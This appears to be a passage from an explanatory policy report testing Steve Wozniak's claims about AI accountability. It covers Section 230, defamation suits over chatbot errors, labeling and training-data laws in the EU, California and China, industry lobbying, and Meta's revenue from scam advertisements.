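Wozniak told CBS that under Section 230 platforms "have no liability at all" for what people post. "It's totally absolute," he said. But the court in his own case held that YouTube could be responsible for its badges, so the protection is not absolute. His description is much more accurate for the scam videos themselves, because under the court's reading YouTube could know about them, profit from them and recommend them without losing its protection.

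The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, drew a similar line in August 2024. It allowed claims that an app's developer had misled its users but blocked claims that the app's design was defective, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Recognizes Section 230 Not a Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card* (2024). In August 2026 the same court held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so a platform that loses on Section 230 at the start of a case can't appeal immediately (Cope, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, 2026).

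Platforms still rely on Section 230 in cases very like Wozniak's. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, that Meta had invoked it against a lawsuit over fake investment advertisements that used real advisers' faces. Meta's position could be weaker where its own AI helps to write an advertisement, since offering such tools makes a platform partly an AI provider. According to Crowell's *The Pipe Not the Posts*, a federal court in California protected a platform that used generative AI to moderate posts, but suggested that AI tools that enhance or revise advertisements might fall outside Section 230.

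### People and outlets that publish AI errors

On its plainest reading, Wozniak's demand is that people answer for what they choose to publish, which is already the ordinary rule. A newspaper is responsible for its articles whether a reporter or a chatbot drafted them, and someone who posts a chatbot's libel under their own name can't escape responsibility simply by blaming the chatbot.

In the United States, a person who copies and publishes a chatbot's answer might avoid liability under Section 230, which protects users as well as platforms, by arguing that "another information content provider" wrote it. The argument would be weaker if the person's prompt had shaped the false statement, because anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content counts as its provider under the law. Goldman has suggested that courts may come to treat the AI model and the user as "some kind of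 co-creators", according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. In the same article, Jess Miers, a lawyer, says it is hard to justify holding AI companies liable when users deliberately get around reasonable safeguards.

Legal responsibility also requires a legal wrong, and many AI errors don't amount to one. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list on which ten of the 15 books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile it, and an outside company had supplied it to the newspaper. None of the three checked it. They were embarrassed, but readers who went looking for the books had no obvious claim against any of them. For errors of this kind, Wozniak's "human editor" has to be a professional norm, because there is little the law can enforce.

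### When the AI provider is the author

Section 230 probably doesn't protect AI providers the way it protects platforms, because a chatbot composes its own answers. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees that it doesn't cover them, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. The counterargument is that a chatbot rearranges what other people wrote in response to a user's request. That describes a search engine quoting a page much better than a chatbot making up a crime.

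A company that isn't protected by Section 230 can still win in court. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, explains that the court relied on ordinary principles of fault. The court found that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent.

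Under that reasoning, Wozniak's call for labels conflicts with his call for accountability, because a warning not to believe a statement can also protect the company that produced it. Someone who republishes the statement without the warning doesn't get that protection, so responsibility moves from the AI provider towards the publisher.

Proving fault is difficult even without a warning, because fault in US defamation law depends on what the speaker knew or should have known, and an algorithm has no intentions in the legal sense. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead consider whether the company designed its system recklessly or failed to correct a false statement after someone reported it. The second test is easier to apply because a complaint leaves a dated record.

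Google faces several of these cases. Baughman's *Defamation by chatbot* describes a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, over AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. On 24 July 2026, Google also lost its attempt to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision lets Starbuck's suit continue but does not make Google liable.

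The Regional Court of Munich went further in June 2026, when it temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that tied two publishing companies to scams. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, reports that Google's AI had confused the publishers with other firms and made connections that appeared in none of the pages it linked to. The court treated the AI overview as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. If the ruling stands, an AI provider can't shift responsibility to its sources by linking to them, at least when the sources don't support what it says.

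### Duties to remove and repay

Lawmakers can also give platforms a specific duty without treating them as if they had written every post. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The duty doesn't depend on who made the image or whether it carries a label. It would not have helped Wozniak, because it doesn't cover financial scams.

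In November 2025, the European Parliament and EU member states provisionally agreed on payment rules that would require banks and other payment firms to refund customers in certain cases, such as when a swindler poses as the customer's own bank. If a platform knew about the fraudulent material and failed to remove it, the payment firm could recover the money from the platform. Victims of the Wozniak scam would probably still have struggled, since the swindlers posed as a celebrity and took bitcoin. But repeated reports like Janet Wozniak's, which made no difference under Section 230, would count against a platform under such a rule.

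### The case against wider liability

The main objection to holding platforms liable is that they would delete lawful speech. Suppose a post earns a platform one cent and has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to $50,000 in damages. The expected cost is five cents, so the platform is better off deleting the post, even though it is almost certainly lawful. The platform doesn't bear the loss to the writer and to the people who would have read the post. People could also easily silence critics by reporting their posts as fraud, and a journalist's video about a scam may look much like the scam.

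The Take It Down Act has this problem in a milder form. A platform risks a penalty if it ignores a valid request but is protected if it removes a lawful image in good faith, so its safest course is to remove whatever people report. The act limits the damage by covering a narrow kind of material that is rarely of public interest. A similar duty for "misleading AI content" would reach satire and political argument, and moderators would have to judge what is true.

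Litigation is expensive even for platforms that win. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that Section 230 is valuable mainly because it ends bad cases early, and Cope objects to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on similar grounds, on behalf of both small and large services. That expense is a good reason to keep some early test, but a weaker reason to ignore what a platform knew, because a court can check fairly cheaply whether someone sent a report and whether the platform acted on it.

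Goldman also worries that if YouTube had to compensate victims whenever criminals hijacked a verified channel, it might stop verifying channels, which would leave everyone worse off. This is a strong argument against making YouTube guarantee every badge, but a weaker one against the narrower allegation that YouTube kept badges on channels it knew criminals had taken over. The fear that platforms will remove too much is also weaker here, since a platform can take down a badge and leave the video up while it investigates. Honest creators might lose their badges for a few days because of false reports, but they would still be able to speak.

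## Have regulators acted, or has money won?

Regulators have acted on labels and training data but have done much less to stop platforms profiting from fraud. By December 2026, the European Union, California and China all had laws in force on marking AI-generated material. The EU and California also required AI providers to describe the data used to train their systems.

Wozniak's remark in May 2023 that the forces that drive for money "usually win out" is too vague to test as it stands, because he gave no date and named no law. Evidence for it would include lawmakers dropping or delaying a rule because companies objected, or setting a penalty so low that breaking the rule was profitable. A binding rule that took effect despite companies' objections and changed what they did would be evidence against it, though one such case wouldn't prove him wrong, because he said "usually". Delays with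 another cause, such as an unfinished technical standard, wouldn't be evidence either way.

### Labeling laws in the EU, California and China

| Law | Who must do what | Penalty | Original start | Start now in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, visible labels | People who use AI professionally must label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
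| EU, hidden marks | AI providers must mark text, images, sound and video | Same | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for existing ones |
| California, AI providers | Those with over a million monthly users must mark images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| California, large platforms | Must show users the provenance data in files | Same | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged |
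| China | AI providers and platforms must add visible and hidden labels | Left to other laws | 1 September 2025 | Unchanged |

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024. The duty to add a visible label covers deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Text needs no label, however, if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it, whereas Wozniak wanted both a label and a responsible human. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, nobody has to label material from before the rules' start date.

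The EU postponed only the hidden marks, and only for systems already on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gave providers of those systems four more months to adapt "without disrupting the market". The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 and wanted it to last until February 2027, but the European Parliament and the member states shortened it. The reason for the delay was partly commercial, but the concession was small, and the same amendments banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The extra time ran out on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) noted that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, so it is too early to judge how strictly regulators will enforce the marking rule.

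Companies also had little time to learn what would satisfy regulators. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) led the drafting of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which gives practical steps for complying with Article 50. The Commission published the final version on 10 June, less than eight weeks before the first duties began. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. The code is voluntary, and under the amended Act, companies that follow it are not legally presumed to have complied.

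So many signatures could mean that the companies gave way, or that the rule required little new work from them. Google's case suggests the second. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026), Massin, who heads the company's EU lobbying, linked the decision to watermarking and C2PA work that Google was already doing. Text is a better test of whether the law changed what companies do, because marking it was much less common. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models as the new duties took effect. The law seems to have brought about that change.

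California delayed its AI Transparency Act by seven months. The stated purpose of the amending bill, AB 853 by State Assembly member Buffy Wicks, was to align the law's start with the EU's, according to LexBlog. AB 853 also made the law stronger. It added duties for large platforms from January 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The platform duty may matter most, because the September audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms left many uploads unlabeled even though most of the files carried a detectable signal. Article 50 does not require platforms to turn such signals into labels, but California will require large platforms to tell users about them.

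California's law requires AI providers to embed a hidden mark, but they only have to offer users the option of a visible one, which a scammer will decline. The penalty may also be too small. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website, puts it at $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. If courts count one violation a day, a company that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which a large AI provider could easily afford. The total could be far higher if courts count every unmarked image as a violation.

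China's government released its labeling rules on 14 March 2025 and began enforcing them on schedule less than six months later. *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (Caixin Global, 2025) reports that the AI provider DeepSeek and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced labels or detection tools. The rules cover text and even virtual scenes, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

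The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell viewers whether a post is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made. Users may ask an AI provider for material without a visible label, but they must accept responsibility for labeling it, and the provider must keep a record of their identity for at least six months. These rules come closer than the EU's or California's to Wozniak's idea that "you can always identify anybody". They are a weaker test of his prediction, because Chinese companies can't openly campaign against their government or expect to overturn its rules in court, and the government has its own reasons to want to know who posts what.

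### Laws on training data

Wozniak asked in 2026 "to know what it was trained on". The EU already had a similar rule. Since 2 August 2025, a company releasing a new general-purpose AI model there has had to publish a summary of its training content, including the websites it drew on most. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models released earlier. The 2026 amendments did not change either date.

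Some companies resisted the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which covers transparency, copyright and safety. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign it, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter. The law still applies to both companies, since the code only helps with compliance.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026, the date given in Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. AI providers must describe their training datasets and state, among other things, whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent. Wozniak had doubted that companies would be open about this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published information by the deadline, though "with varying degrees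 of detail", according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*.

xAI sued instead. It argued that the law would expose trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech. JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense* reports that the judge rejected both arguments at this stage, so xAI must publish while its lawsuit continues. This is some of the best evidence against Wozniak's prediction, because a rich company tried to stop a rule and lost the first round.

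But the laws require less than Wozniak wanted. A company can disclose in its summary that a model was trained on news sites without naming any article, and neither law requires the sentence-by-sentence citations he called for at Lehigh University. Companies may have accepted these laws more readily because they can comply with fairly general disclosures.

### Lobbying and the fight over state laws

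In the United States, the AI industry has mainly tried to replace state laws with a single, lighter national rule. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who share that aim. In contrast, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favor AI regulation.

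Spending of this kind shows what companies want but not whether they get it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters later tried and failed to add it to the annual defense bill. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

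An executive order can't repeal a state law. The legal directory Best Lawyers reports that lawyers across the industry have given the same advice since the order, which is to comply with the state laws in force. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in November 2026 that the latest state attorney general elections pointed to more enforcement in 2027, including on AI.

Colorado fits Wozniak's prediction better. It passed a broad AI law in 2024 to protect people from discrimination by automated systems, then delayed its start from February to June 2026 after businesses objected. On 14 May 2026, before the law took effect, the governor signed a bill repealing and replacing it, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The replacement still requires businesses to tell people before using such systems in important decisions.

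Trump seemed to go further in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. "We oppose any form of robust regulation," he said, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). As worded, his statement rejects nearly everything Wozniak has asked governments to do.

But CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation", and so does Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), which quotes the whole sentence. "Globalist" is more likely, since Trump was addressing foreign leaders and had often rejected international rules on AI. If so, he was mainly opposing global governance, and Wozniak himself had said in 2023 that there "never can be" such governance. Trump added that he opposed "anything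 to control and stifle" the technology, which could cover American rules too, but he also said that its "bad elements" needed careful management. The speech is evidence of his administration's attitude, but it did not change any law.

### When fraud pays

Wozniak complained that big technology firms "feel they can kind of get away with anything". The strongest support for that complaint is a Reuters investigation of Meta, published in November 2025. In internal documents obtained by Reuters, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only when its software calculated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices to discourage them, which also brought in more money from those who stayed.

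In the documents, Meta compared this income with the likely penalties. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk, and it expected fines of up to $1 billion. At that rate, it would earn back $1 billion in about seven weeks. According to one document from early 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

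Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a "selective view" of the company's work against fraud. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but gave no corrected figure. He denied that the 0.15% was a hard limit, and said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. These answers cast more doubt on the total than on the comparison with the fines. Even if the riskiest advertisements brought in half as much as the document stated, they would cover a $1 billion fine in about 15 weeks.

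In March 2026, however, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Her lawyers blamed the design of the services rather than the posts she saw, which helped them avoid the Section 230 defense that defeated most of Wozniak's case. The damages were a few million dollars, far too little to trouble either company, but thousands of similar claims are pending. If the verdict survives the companies' appeals, they could face large costs for the way they design their products. The verdict would not necessarily help victims of fraudulent advertisements, because their losses depend on what a swindler posted.

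### Other reasons for delay

Some rules are late because the technical work behind them is late. The EU's longest postponement covers "high-risk" AI. Its 2026 amendments moved the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, on the grounds that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Industry pressure also contributed. In July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI provider Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. They got 12 to 16 months for high-risk AI and nothing for general-purpose models. The missing standards were a real problem, but they also gave lawmakers a respectable reason to grant part of what industry wanted.

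American lawmakers also have to respect free speech, which includes a right not to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses state plain facts. Wilson Sonsini's *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States* describes a law requiring shops to tell customers when they use personal data to set an individual price. A court upheld it in October 2025 because the notice was "purely factual and uncontroversial", although the retailers have appealed. A "Made with AI" label on a shoe advertisement would probably meet that standard.

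Political speech has stronger protection. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because the required label was so large that it would have filled the screen of a parody video. Pillsbury's *New California AI Laws* reports that platforms have challenged the state's rules on AI content by citing free speech and their protection from liability. A politician may therefore write a narrow labeling law because of the courts rather than donors.

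Concern for small firms explains some of the gaps. California exempts AI providers with a million or fewer monthly users. The EU caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two limits in its law, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million faces a maximum of €600,000 instead of €15 million. The 2026 amendments extended that cap to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the medium-sized category. These concessions are reasonable, since a start-up can't afford Google's compliance staff, but California's exemption also lets swindlers use tools that don't have to mark their output.

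Wozniak's own explanation, that nobody can regulate what they can't define, has had little success so far. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) defines AI as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives" how to produce its output. xAI made a similar argument against the training-data law, complaining that the legislature had not defined "dataset". The judge replied that the company "seems to understand and use with ease 'dataset' throughout its Complaint".
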